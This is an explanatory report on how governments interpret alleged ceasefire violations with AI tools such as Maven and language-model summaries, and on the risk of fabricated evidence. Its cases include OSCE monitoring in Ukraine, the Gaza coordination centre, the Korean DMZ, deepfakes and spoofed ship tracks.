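# Government reliance on AI to interpret alleged ceasefire violations, and the risk of fabricated evidence

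## What counts as a ceasefire violation and who decides

A ceasefire is an arrangement to stop fighting, and accusations of violations tend to follow soon after. An accusation usually starts with a report up the chain of command, for example that soldiers near the line heard firing at night or that a camera recorded a flash. Officials then have to decide what happened, often within hours and with only part of the evidence. They risk restarting the war by answering an accident with artillery, or inviting another attack by not responding to a real one. To help make these decisions, governments increasingly use AI to interpret sensor data and video, some of which may be fake.

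There is no agreed definition of a ceasefire. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies, counts any arrangement in which at least one party commits to stop the violence, temporarily or permanently, so a one-sided declaration qualifies. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), from the United Nations' Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), which supports mediators, describes a ceasefire more narrowly, as a formal written agreement between two or more parties with a start time, a geographical area, a list of permitted and prohibited activities, and some way of checking compliance. The difference matters because a *ceasefire violation* is an act, deliberate or accidental, that breaks a specific term of a ceasefire agreement.

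*Monitoring* means observing whether the parties keep to the ceasefire, in person or by technical means. *Verification* means checking whether a party has complied with a particular term of the ceasefire, or what happened in a particular incident. *Attribution* means deciding which party and, if possible, which unit caused an incident.

In the UN's model, observers or sensors first pick up an event, and a verification team then corroborates it and compares it with the agreement. If the event counts as a violation and the agreement provides for an inquiry, investigators with forensic skills try to establish who was responsible. An oversight body then reviews their findings and assigns blame. UN DPPA notes that early, preliminary ceasefires may have no capacity for verification at all. Some monitoring is "passive", meaning that monitors collect reports from dedicated or public sources and have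 little or no means of checking them.

### The questions inside an allegation

The statement "they broke the ceasefire" contains at least five claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

1. **Did it happen?** A bang in the dark may be a mortar, an old mine or a training exercise. Many violations happen at night, which makes mistakes easier.
2. **Did it break a term?** This depends on the text. The 1993 agreement in Liberia prohibited importing arms, altering military positions and using propaganda to incite hostilities. The 2006 agreement in Burundi defined the ceasefire largely by acts against civilians, including torture, detention on ethnic or political grounds and the recruitment of children. Shifting a gun to a new hilltop would clearly break the Liberian term, but it does not appear in the Burundian definition.
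3. **Who did it?** The other side's army is only one candidate. Armed groups that never signed the agreement may be active in the same area. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a study of monitoring technology for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adds that cheap drones make it easier for rogue actors to harass the other side or to stage an attack and blame someone else.
4. **Did anyone order it?** A frightened sentry, a local commander with a grudge and a government that has decided to resume the war can all produce the same explosion. Footage of a shell landing holds almost no information on this point. Intercepted orders, or a pattern across many incidents, hold rather more.
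5. **How serious is it?** A rifle shot over an empty field and a strike on a barracks may both be violations. Kemp thinks it would be untenable to report every burst of small-arms fire, so the parties have to agree on a threshold. Minor breaches still matter, since UN DPPA warns that complaints may spike after a signing and that even small infractions can escalate quickly.

An official can be certain of the first answer without having any evidence for the fourth. The danger is that officials will let their confidence in the earlier answers carry over to the later ones, and conclude that an attack must have been deliberate because the explosion was real and the video is clear.

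### What monitoring is for

Each party knows roughly what its own troops did, but Clayton and Sticher, in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, give three reasons to monitor a ceasefire anyway. First, monitors can establish who committed a violation, and a party that expects to be named has more to lose politically by breaking its word. Second, monitoring helps to tell accidents from deliberate attacks, which lowers the risk that a mistake restarts the war. Third, monitors can give early warning by reporting activity other than shooting, such as troops massing behind the line, so that neither party can quietly use the pause to gain a military advantage.

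Some of these benefits are more time-sensitive than others. Naming a culprit can still hurt the culprit a month later, but a finding that a shell was a stray round is useful only if it arrives before the retaliation, and a warning about massing troops has to come before they move. Fast automated analysis can therefore help most with the last two, where officials also have the least time to notice an error.

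### Who judges

The parties' own military and intelligence services will usually be the first to judge an alleged violation, because they are already there and have sensors. In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) point out that Russia and Ukraine both operate many of the surveillance technologies that a monitoring mission would want, and will keep many of them after the fighting stops. A mission's own drones and cameras would give the two armies little information they could not collect themselves. The purpose of the equipment is to give a neutral referee an independent view.

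An intelligence service has good reason to give its own government accurate information, because its mistakes endanger the country's soldiers. But in public, that government can report the other side's breaches, leave out its own, and withhold the underlying evidence as secret.

Third-party monitors are outsiders whom both parties accept, such as the UN, a regional organisation, a group of states or sometimes a national body. They have less reason to favour one side, but they need the parties' consent, including access to both sides of the line and guarantees that nobody will shoot at them. Kemp notes that the parties may also see little difference between monitoring and spying. Monitors have reason to be cautious about publicly blaming one army, because they may quickly lose its cooperation.

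A *joint commission* is a body in which the parties to a ceasefire, often with a third party, examine incidents and complaints. Charap and colleagues reviewed research on ceasefires after wars between states and concluded that such commissions appear to be the most useful method of resolving disputes. Officers who meet regularly can settle small incidents locally and pass only the hard cases upward. Most ceasefire agreements require decisions to be made by consensus or majority vote, and a third party sometimes holds the deciding vote. Myanmar's 2015 commission had seats for the army, the ethnic armed organisations and civil society, but no role for international third parties.

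This arrangement is weak because the people judging an incident represent the parties accused of it, and under a consensus rule either side can block a finding against itself. A party can also leave. Russian and Ukrainian officers staffed a joint centre from 2015 to coordinate the ceasefire and record violations, but the Russian staff had withdrawn by 2017.

### What the OSCE mission could and could not establish

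Much of what people know about these problems comes from eastern Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia and Ukraine, ran a Special Monitoring Mission there from 2014 to 2022. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes it as the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation. Towards the end, the mission had more than 1,300 members, almost 700 of them monitors, and used cameras, drones and satellite imagery.

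The OSCE states created the mission in March 2014, before the war in the Donbas region began. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 then assigned it to monitor a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), which draws on interviews with former staff and officials, explains that nobody updated the mandate, largely for fear that the 57 states would fail to agree on a new one.

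As a result, the monitors had no agreed definition of a violation, only phrases such as "ban on firing". They also had no agreed location for the line of contact, so it was hard to tell whether a howitzer had moved far enough back from it.

The OSCE mission documented over 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021, or nearly 700 a day. Its daily report issued on 23 February 2022, the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion, listed 528 violations in the Donetsk region, including 345 explosions, and 1,182 in the Luhansk region, including 1,075 explosions (OSCE, 2022). Since explosions are part of the count, a violation was apparently something close to a single detonation or burst of fire. The total of 1,710 is therefore a rough measure of how much shooting the mission detected. It can't be used to work out how many separate incidents there were, let alone how many times a commander decided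 to open fire.

The numbers also depended on where monitors could go. The mission could in theory work anywhere in Ukraine, but it often met obstruction in areas outside government control. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that this led to too much emphasis on government-held territory. A higher count in one place may therefore reflect better access as well as more firing.

The largest gap was attribution. The mission was mandated to establish and report facts about specific incidents, and it did not determine which side had committed a violation. Kemp concludes that when public reports list violations without attribution, the parties pick out the entries that suit them, either to blame the other side or to question the monitors' objectivity. Suppose a report records forty explosions near a village on the government side. Ukraine can cite that entry as evidence of incoming fire, and Russia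 can cite it as evidence of Ukrainian guns firing outward. If the monitors decline to settle the matter, each side can also call them biased.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz also found that Russia repeatedly raised individual violations at every level of the negotiations, even in phone calls between heads of state. This drew attention away from the political issues and supported Russia's claim that Ukraine was not complying.

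The neutral wording persisted to the end. The opening sentence of the OSCE (2022) spot report from 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, describes "heavy exchanges of fire along the full length of the contact line" and attacks near infrastructure and bases throughout the country, without naming an attacker.

Verjee lists the lack of attribution among the factors that substantially weakened the mission, though he accepts that assigning blame would probably have made the monitors' work harder. *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls for explicit authority to attribute violations publicly whenever possible and warns that ambiguity encourages cheating. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, however, report that some experts consider attribution unnecessary in certain cases, or even harmful to a ceasefire, and that certainty is hard to reach.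 A former mission member told them that the number of recorded violations did not matter without political follow-up.

Attribution seems well justified for a small number of serious incidents, where a credible finding could change what governments do. It seems much harder to justify for 1,710 detonations and bursts in one reporting period, because no investigative team could work through them all and a rushed attempt would produce many doubtful findings.

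### The truce of 9 to 11 May 2026

A short truce in the Russia-Ukraine war shows how two sides can reach different counts of violations without either inventing any. In early May 2026 each side declared a ceasefire unilaterally, and then US President Donald Trump announced one for 9 to 11 May. *Sitrep for May 9-11, 2026* (2026), by the open-source monitoring group Conflict Intelligence Team, reports that the unilateral declarations made little difference. Attacks from 6 to 8 May, including long-range strikes, caused civilian casualties. Once Trump's truce took effect, the long-range strikes stopped, but drone raids continued near the border and the front, and fighting went on in some sectors.

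The number of violations depends on how a ceasefire is defined. Some of the attacks before 9 May may count as violations if a one-sided declaration is a ceasefire, but none of them do if a ceasefire requires an agreement. Under an awkward middle position, a declaration binds only the side that made it, so a government can accuse its enemy of ignoring a pause that the enemy never promised to observe.

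The death toll also depends on the dates counted, and including a few hours before the truce can more than double it. Conflict Intelligence Team lists 14 civilians reported killed between the evening of 8 May and the evening of 10 May, but places only six of those deaths on 9 and 10 May, within the truce.

Accurate reports can also give opposite impressions, depending on which incidents they list. The incidents that the group itemises for 9 and 10 May killed five people and injured 23 in territory under Ukrainian control, and killed one and injured 26 in Russia and the areas it occupies. (These counts leave out six people in Kharkiv with acute stress reactions, and the itemised injuries fall somewhat short of the group's overall figure of 61.) The incidents in Ukrainian-controlled territory include drone attacks on a civilian car in the Kupiansk district and a fire truck in the Dnipropetrovsk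 region. Those in Russia and the occupied areas include strikes on a supermarket and a pharmacy in a village in Russia's Belgorod region, which injured six people. A Ukrainian spokesman could truthfully read out only the first set and a Russian spokesman only the second, and their audiences would come away with opposite ideas of who broke the truce.

These are also only the incidents that harmed civilians. Adding every exchange of fire between soldiers would make the total far larger, and it would be much harder to tell who fired first.

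### Where AI and fabricated material come in

Charap and colleagues recommend using AI to reduce the number of people needed to interpret the data, because nobody can look closely at every camera feed, drone video and acoustic reading along a front this long. An *AI decision-support system* is software that processes data and offers findings or options, which a person may accept or reject. An *AI assessment* is a statement about what happened, such as "probable mortar fire from the eastern side of the river", that the system produces wholly or largely from sensor, video or text data.

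*Fabricated material* means video, images, audio, documents or sensor readings that someone has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Kemp sees a real risk that one of the parties could tamper with monitoring data, either to hide its own violations or to discredit the other side. Inventing an explosion is probably harder than using a real one that monitors have already logged without attribution. A forger can then add a false video or intercepted call that appears to show who fired and on whose orders.

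## How sensor and video data become an AI assessment

Suppose a mortar bomb lands near a village in a buffer zone at 2 a.m. Sensors record a flash and a bang. Software picks these out of hours of uneventful data and labels them. Other software matches the labels from different sensors and marks a single event on a map. A language model, an AI that produces text, turns the map entries into a paragraph. An official then reads the paragraph or an aide's shorter version.

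Not every government automates all of these steps, and people can check the output at any of them. But each step makes the material shorter and easier to read, partly by leaving out how certain each claim is and which source it came from.

### What the sensors record

Grand-Clément, in *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, a 2022 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes 18 technologies that monitors could use from a distance. She concludes that they suit monitoring better than verification, and large-scale activity better than small or private acts. These are the sources that matter most for an explosion or a crossing:

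| Source | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | A flash, smoke, or people and vehicles crossing a line, with the time and place | Narrow field of view; fog and foliage block it; soldiers can shoot it out |
| Drones | A moving person or vehicle, or a crater seen from above | Small rotor drones fly for only 20 to 30 minutes; bad weather and jamming can ground them |
| Satellites | Changes between two passes, such as moved guns or damaged buildings | They pass at predictable times; cloud blocks ordinary cameras, though not radar satellites |
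| Ground radar | The position and speed of an object, in darkness or fog | It sees only along a direct line, and the data need an expert reader |
| Acoustic sensors | Gunfire or artillery, and roughly where it came from | They pick up every other loud noise too |
| Infrasound sensors (very low sound) | Explosions 25 to 40 km away, in tests of prototypes | Rain, snow and severe cold interfere |
| Seismic sensors | Ground vibration from blasts or heavy vehicles | Results depend on the soil; they may miss a person on foot |
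| Online video and public posts | Close detail that no official sensor caught | The place, date and editing history may be unknown, and people can post fakes |

Several microphones can locate a bang by comparing when the sound reached each of them. That location may be where the shell landed, but attribution depends more on where the gun was. Finding the gun takes another signal, such as the sound of the shot or a radar track of the shell in flight. Kemp thinks that combining seismic and infrasound data with short-range acoustic sensors could help with attribution. Even an exact firing position shows who fired only if investigators also know who was there at the time.

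Intent is even harder to determine. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026) describes an incident on 6 January 2026, ten days after Thailand and Cambodia agreed a ceasefire. An explosion injured a Thai soldier, and Cambodia reported that someone on its side had negligently fired a weapon. Sensor data alone could not confirm that account.

Video of people also may not show the purpose of their actions. *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line* (Ganot, 2026) describes drone footage of men digging and moving a concealed bucket beyond the Yellow Line, the edge of the area that Israeli troops hold in Gaza. Israeli reservists suspected the men were preparing something hostile. They may have been right, but they inferred that purpose from what they already believed about the men, since the camera recorded only their actions.

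### From signals to labels

The next step turns hours of video or sound into a list of detections, such as "vehicle", "person" or "explosion", each with a time and a place. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, works this way. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. A person can then confirm or reject the label.

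Detection models usually attach a score to each label, and the software displays only labels that score above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, detections scored 0.51 and 0.99 can look the same on screen. The scores can also mislead people who do see them. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that the model is right nine times out of ten only if someone has checked this with similar cameras, terrain and weather.

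Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario with technical notes made with the AI Now Institute, shows how a cut-off turns a likelihood score into a classification. In the scenario, software rates how likely a man is to belong to the enemy army and gives him 7 out of 10, which meets the cut-off, so the system classifies him as a member. The analyst is supposed to review the evidence behind the score but has three minutes and skips part of it.

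An analyst can see a false alarm on the screen and reject it, but events that the model misses do not appear there. If a sector shows no detections, the analyst may conclude that nothing happened in it. Checking for missed events requires someone to watch some of the footage that the software did not flag.

### Matching detections from different sensors

A single detection is rarely conclusive, so the software searches for others that fit it. It then combines the separate labels from cameras, microphones, radar and online posts into one event on a map. In 2024 the US command responsible for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project behind Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

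Matching sounds to flashes gets harder as explosions become more frequent. Sound takes about 90 seconds to travel 30 kilometres, so the software has to subtract the travel time before it can pair a distant bang with a flash on camera. The OSCE mission listed 1,075 explosions in the Luhansk region on the eve of the 2022 invasion, or one every 80 seconds if they were spread evenly over a day. At that rate, the next explosion may well happen before the sound of the last one reaches a distant sensor. The software could then pair the flash of one shell with the bang of another and place the gun on the wrong side of the line.

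Matching also tends to hide where the information came from. An analyst who had to walk between terminals knew which system had supplied each fact. On a shared map, the reader sees one icon and has to open it to learn whether it is based on a radar track, a soldier's report or a clip from Telegram. If the software counts the clip and an automated alert about it as two detections, the event will look better supported than it is.

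### The summary and the briefing

A language model can now read the map entries and answer questions about them in ordinary prose. In March 2026 Palantir, the company that builds Maven's software, described two examples. In the first, another firm's AI detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and a language-model assistant let users query them. In the second, the assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. An anonymous official at the US imagery intelligence agency claimed that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

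A fluent summary can turn several uncertain findings into one unqualified statement. For example, a summary might read, "A mortar fired from the eastern bank at 02:04." The evidence might make it 90 per cent likely that there was an explosion, 80 per cent likely that a mortar caused it if there was one, and 70 per cent likely that the mortar was on the eastern bank if a mortar was the cause. The chance that the whole sentence is true is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. An official who reads the sentence without those figures would probably assume a much higher chance.

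Statements about motive are more worrying. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the imagery agency, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. That is plausible if the model has intercepted orders to work from. If it has only a list of flashes and vehicles, anything it writes about intent has to come from its training or from assumptions in the question, such as the assumption in "Why did they attack?" that the event was an attack.

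Intercepted messages pose a further difficulty because a model may have translated them before an analyst reads them. In Airwars' scenario, the words "launching soon" in a translated text message trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst does not speak the regional dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

Developers can limit these losses by making the model attach a source and a confidence level to each claim, and by separating observations from inferences. This helps only if the labels are still in the final briefing, where people often shorten the assessment further.

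People also leave out doubts without AI. On 31 October 2025 an American drone filmed men looting an aid truck in Gaza. The next day, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, referred to "suspected Hamas operatives" in the text of its statement. But the statement's title, *US Drone Observes Aid Truck Looted by Hamas in Gaza* (2025), names Hamas without qualification. Gaza's authorities denied the accusation, according to The New Arab's *Gaza authorities hit back at US claim of 'Hamas suspects' looting aid* (2025). An official who read only the title would not have known that CENTCOM had expressed doubt.

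### Maven in use

Maven is the clearest case of a government relying on such a chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones and satellites were collecting more imagery than analysts could watch. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it formal approval and its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for the 2027 financial year. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

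In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

These figures measure speed and staffing. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives no error rate, so its analysis does not show how many of the 1,000 targets were correctly identified. A fast targeting system is not necessarily good at judging ceasefire violations, because a targeting cell needs to know what and where an object is, while a government that suspects a violation also has to know whether the agreement permits the object to be there and who ordered it to move.

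The language model inside such a system can change too. Maven's text functions have run on Anthropic's Claude model. In 2026, after a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Tests of the old model would be of little use in judging a replacement, whose summaries may convey uncertainty differently or contain different mistakes. The official reading those summaries may not notice the change.

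### The coordination centre for Gaza

In 2022 Grand-Clément found that no ceasefire mission had used AI. The best-documented possible case since then is the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. CENTCOM created it on 17 October 2025, a week after the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect, according to Long War Journal's *An inside look at the US-backed Civil-Military Coordination Center for Gaza stabilization* (2025). By December about 600 people worked there each day, including about 150 American soldiers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *What is the Civil-Military Coordination Center for Gaza?* (2025).

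CENTCOM announced that it would monitor the ceasefire from the centre's operations floor, where staff could assess events in real time. American drones flew over Gaza with Israel's consent to support the monitoring. Officials interviewed for JNS's *This is how the US oversees the Gaza ceasefire* gave the impression that Washington wanted a picture of events independent of Israel's.

There is less evidence of AI at the centre, and most of it comes from the press. +972 Magazine reported that a seating chart listed a "Maven Field Service Representative" and that presentations at the centre included Palantir's logo and Dataminr's name. Responsible Statecraft republished the article as *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target*. Dataminr sells AI software that scans social media for signs of unfolding events. Neither company responded to the magazine's questions. A US Army photograph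 in the article, dated 12 November 2025, shows American and German personnel in front of a monitor running Palantir software.

So Palantir's software was very probably in use there, and somebody had at least considered Dataminr's. It is less clear what the staff did with these tools. The magazine argues that they could help map people's connections to militants and compile lists of people to detain or kill, but it infers this from what the products can do elsewhere. Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026) points to a more mundane use, tracking aid deliveries. None of these reports shows that anyone at the centre used AI to decide whether a party had broken the ceasefire.

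Gazeta.ru's *СМИ узнали о закрытии американской миссии в секторе Газа* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report from May 2026, describes an American plan to close the centre, hand its functions to the US-led International Stabilization Force and cut the American troops involved from 190 to 40. In August a new mechanism for monitoring violations began work. The Yeshiva World's *GAZA MONITORING* quotes Nickolay Mladenov, who represents the US-backed Board of Peace in Gaza, as promising that "every verified violation will be addressed". It is unclear whether AI is used to verify violations.

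### Plans for Ukraine

The systems for Ukraine are still mainly plans. The United States reportedly plans to lead the technical monitoring of a future ceasefire, and one proposal would give a role to the EU Satellite Centre, which analyses satellite imagery. Both would require a ceasefire longer than the three-day truce of May 2026.

Two satellite images taken a day apart can show whether howitzers have left a withdrawal zone, and both sides could buy commercial images of the same place to check the finding. But the images would rarely show who fired a mortar between the two passes.

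Kemp offers a fuller design, though his paper sets out options rather than an agreed mission. Satellites, drones, tethered balloons, radar, cameras and ground sensors would send data to a coordination centre that both parties could use and trust, and AI would help synthesise the information there. He expects the centre to need third parties for the analysis. He also warns against ranking sensor data above human monitors' reports, since the parties might then shirk responsibility for violations that no sensor recorded.

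### The case for AI in a buffer zone

Kemp expects a ceasefire in Ukraine to involve a front line of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. Monitors would have to watch at least 15,000 square kilometres, much of it mined. Drones and cameras can cover more of that area than patrols can, especially at night, but someone has to review the images. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites collect in a single day.

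The strongest argument for automated detection seems to be that, realistically, nobody would watch most of the footage without it, though critics often compare AI with a careful human analyst. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and no one ever reviewed the recordings. A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if it directs people to the relevant parts of the video.

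Bosack, a former deputy secretary of the UN Command body that supervises the Korean armistice, adds that machines can keep soldiers apart. He points out that patrols in a buffer zone can step on mines or run into each other. Replacing some patrols with cameras and drones would put fewer people at risk and reduce chance encounters that could turn into a firefight. Operating the equipment from a few hubs would also cost less than stationing troops along the whole line.

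### South Korea's plans and Bosack's five dilemmas

South Korea is trying to automate the guarding of the Korean demilitarised zone, a strip 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide with an estimated two million mines and unexploded shells. Thousands of cameras already monitor the zone, and a falling population is leaving the army with fewer soldiers to guard it. The government's *Defense Innovation* plans set out three phases. In the first, drones, robots and remotely controlled weapons supplement the troops. In the second, fewer soldiers remain and operators supervise from a hub in the rear. In the third, the systems run autonomously and people step in only when something goes wrong.

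Part of the first phase is already in place. The army has installed remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns and begun using AI recognition software on its cameras. The hub and autonomous operation are still planned.

Bosack supports using such technology in principle but identifies legal, moral, technological, practical and security dilemmas that the South Korean plan does not directly address.

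Most ceasefire agreements do not mention AI or drones, which creates a legal dilemma. If a party reads an agreement as permitting only what it lists, any new device in the zone is a violation. The 1953 Korean armistice has no provisions for uncrewed systems, and South Korea has not discussed its monitoring drones with the North. A drone sent to investigate an alleged violation could therefore be a violation itself.

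Software can misidentify people, which raises the moral question of whether a machine should ever be able to fire at them. Defectors sometimes cross the Korean Demilitarized Zone, and a system that detects only that someone is crossing the line cannot tell a defector from an infiltrator. North Korean soldiers also do manual labour there, and an axe can look like a rifle on a thermal camera.

That example also helps explain the technological problem that peace monitoring differs from the jobs for which armies buy their systems. A detector might flag 95 per cent of people carrying rifles and wrongly flag 5 per cent of people carrying tools. On a battlefield where half the people carry rifles and the other half carry tools, 95 per cent of its alerts will be correct. If only one person in a thousand carries a rifle, as might happen in a buffer zone, and the rest carry tools, only about 2 per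 cent of its alerts will be correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both places, but an operator who learned to trust its alerts in war would be wrong about nearly all of them in the buffer zone.

Errors also have different consequences in a ceasefire. In battle, a commander may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one attacker, but in a buffer zone each false alarm could lead to an accusation against the other side. A system built for war also does not need to represent the terms of a ceasefire. It may correctly report armed men but have no data showing that the agreement allows a small police force to carry weapons there. Bosack therefore wants monitors to buy equipment designed for peace monitoring, but he notes that commercial products built for this terrain do not exist either.

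The practical dilemma covers equipment failures. A drone that loses contact with its operator may drift across the border, and a machine gun can keep firing after the operator releases the trigger. The only known problem so far with South Korea's remote weapons is that a gun failed to fire during an exchange of shots in May 2020. Bosack worries more about haste, because the government wants to show results quickly and the army has less time to train operators and test the systems in the field.

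In a security dilemma, each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Former enemies tend to assume the worst, so if one side brings in new surveillance systems, the other will probably do the same, and both may end up less safe. North Korean drones entered South Korea's airspace in 2014, 2017 and 2022. South Korea sent drones to drop leaflets on Pyongyang in October 2024, so North Korean officers have little reason to believe that the next drone over the zone is only there to monitor it.

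Bosack recommends that the parties write any AI or uncrewed system into their agreement before using it, tell each other what it is for, and keep a person in control of anything that can use force. He would allow fixed, unarmed surveillance systems to run autonomously. That exception seems reasonable for collecting data, but it is riskier if the system also selects what to report, because misidentifying an axe as a rifle can lead a commander to open fire.

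## How fabricated material enters official channels

In the cases described so far, the sensors recorded something real, even if software or a hurried analyst misread it. With fabricated material, someone has chosen what the official will see. A good fake often contains much that is true, so an analyst who checks only the true parts will find nothing wrong.

| Kind | What is false | What may still be true |
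|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated scene | Everything on the screen | Something similar may have happened at that place |
| Altered real recording | A person, an object or some words | The place and the rest of the footage |
| Genuine recording with a false date or place | The caption | Everything on the screen |
| False satellite image | The damage, the equipment or the name of the site | The general layout |
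| False tracking or sensor signals | The position or the reading | The ship or sensor exists |
| Tampered monitoring records | An entry, or a gap where an entry should be | The rest of the log |

A false date or place in a caption can mislead an official just as badly, even though the recording itself is unaltered. Staged scenes do not fit neatly into any row, because the camera records real people who are acting. In March 2023, pro-Russian figures circulated dashcam footage that seemed to show Ukrainian soldiers harassing a woman. Looking for signs of AI would not have exposed the video, but Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) describes how investigators traced the scene to an area deep inside Russian-held territory.

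The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel produced several of these kinds within days. ORF Middle East, a research institute, lists a wholly generated video of missiles hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. It also lists genuine footage of an Israeli strike on a Yemeni port in July 2024, which people shared as footage of an Iranian strike on an American airbase in Saudi Arabia.

The false satellite image on the list began as a real Google Earth picture of the US naval base in Bahrain. Someone altered it with AI, and from about 1 March it circulated as a picture of Al Udeid, an airbase in Qatar. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, published an altered Google Earth image as proof that Iran had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. The two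 images are probably the same.

Fact-checkers took roughly one to three days to expose each of these three fakes, while an official judging an alleged violation may have only hours. The usual way to check a satellite image is to compare it with another of the same place, but second images had become harder to get. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. A small monitoring mission might be unable to check an image without these companies, though a government with its own satellites could.

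In May 2025, after India and Pakistan had agreed to a truce, an altered video appeared to show President Trump accusing India of breaking it with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. The subject was plausible because the two countries were accusing each other of violations at the time. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced the footage to a White House news conference in September 2020. Facebook users had viewed the video more than 344,000 times. Full Fact mentions no official who acted on it.

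### False ship positions

The best-documented false tracking data concern ships, which broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS) to help avoid collisions. Shore stations receive the broadcasts, and public websites and commercial data services redistribute them.

In February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish navy ships on manoeuvres, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* explains how the analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in those tracks and searched for it in worldwide data. Nearly 100 American and European naval vessels had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021. For 15 ships from seven countries, Bergman could compare the track with a satellite image taken at the same time, and none of the images showed the ship.

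Some of these voyages would have been serious incidents if they had happened. One track put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Another, on 18 and 19 June 2021, showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to a naval base in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odesa.

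On 23 June the Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. An analyst who had believed the earlier false track could easily have mistaken the real voyage for a second provocation in a week.

The ships do not seem to have broadcast the false positions. A sailor nearby would probably have noticed nothing, but an analyst ashore would have seen an incursion on the screen. Software that merges many data feeds, such as Maven, would receive the same false data as the analyst.

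Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. Bergman said he did not know how the data got into the databases, according to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the Defender track was a warning to the crew. That would point towards Russia, but the suspected tracks also include two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. The forger may have been less partisan than Nielsen's theory suggests, or may have included those two tracks to disguise who was responsible.

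### Public posts

Intelligence services collect public posts as *open-source intelligence* (OSINT), which is information open to anyone, including social media, news and commercial satellite images. Analysts can check the past accuracy of an agent or a radar, but they can't do this for an unknown account with no record. The person who posted a video also may not have filmed it.

A video supposedly of the Israeli strike on Evin prison in Tehran shows how far such a post can spread. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June 2025, the day before its ceasefire with Iran. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the timing in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, written for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18 local time. At 12:05, an account on X posted the video, which appeared to show the prison entrance blowing up. The earliest genuine video of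 the aftermath that the researchers found on X was posted about a minute later.

The account belonged to a network of more than 50 fake profiles. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, most likely ran the network. A forged video posted during the attack is good evidence that the operators knew about the attack beforehand. Their identity is less certain, because the researchers inferred it by weighing competing explanations.

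Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted the clip on his own account. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD also used it, then removed it and added disclaimers, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). DW concluded that someone had probably made the clip with AI from an old photograph of the gate, partly because the shrubs in it had no leaves in June. It is unclear where Saar got the clip or whether he knew it was probably fake.

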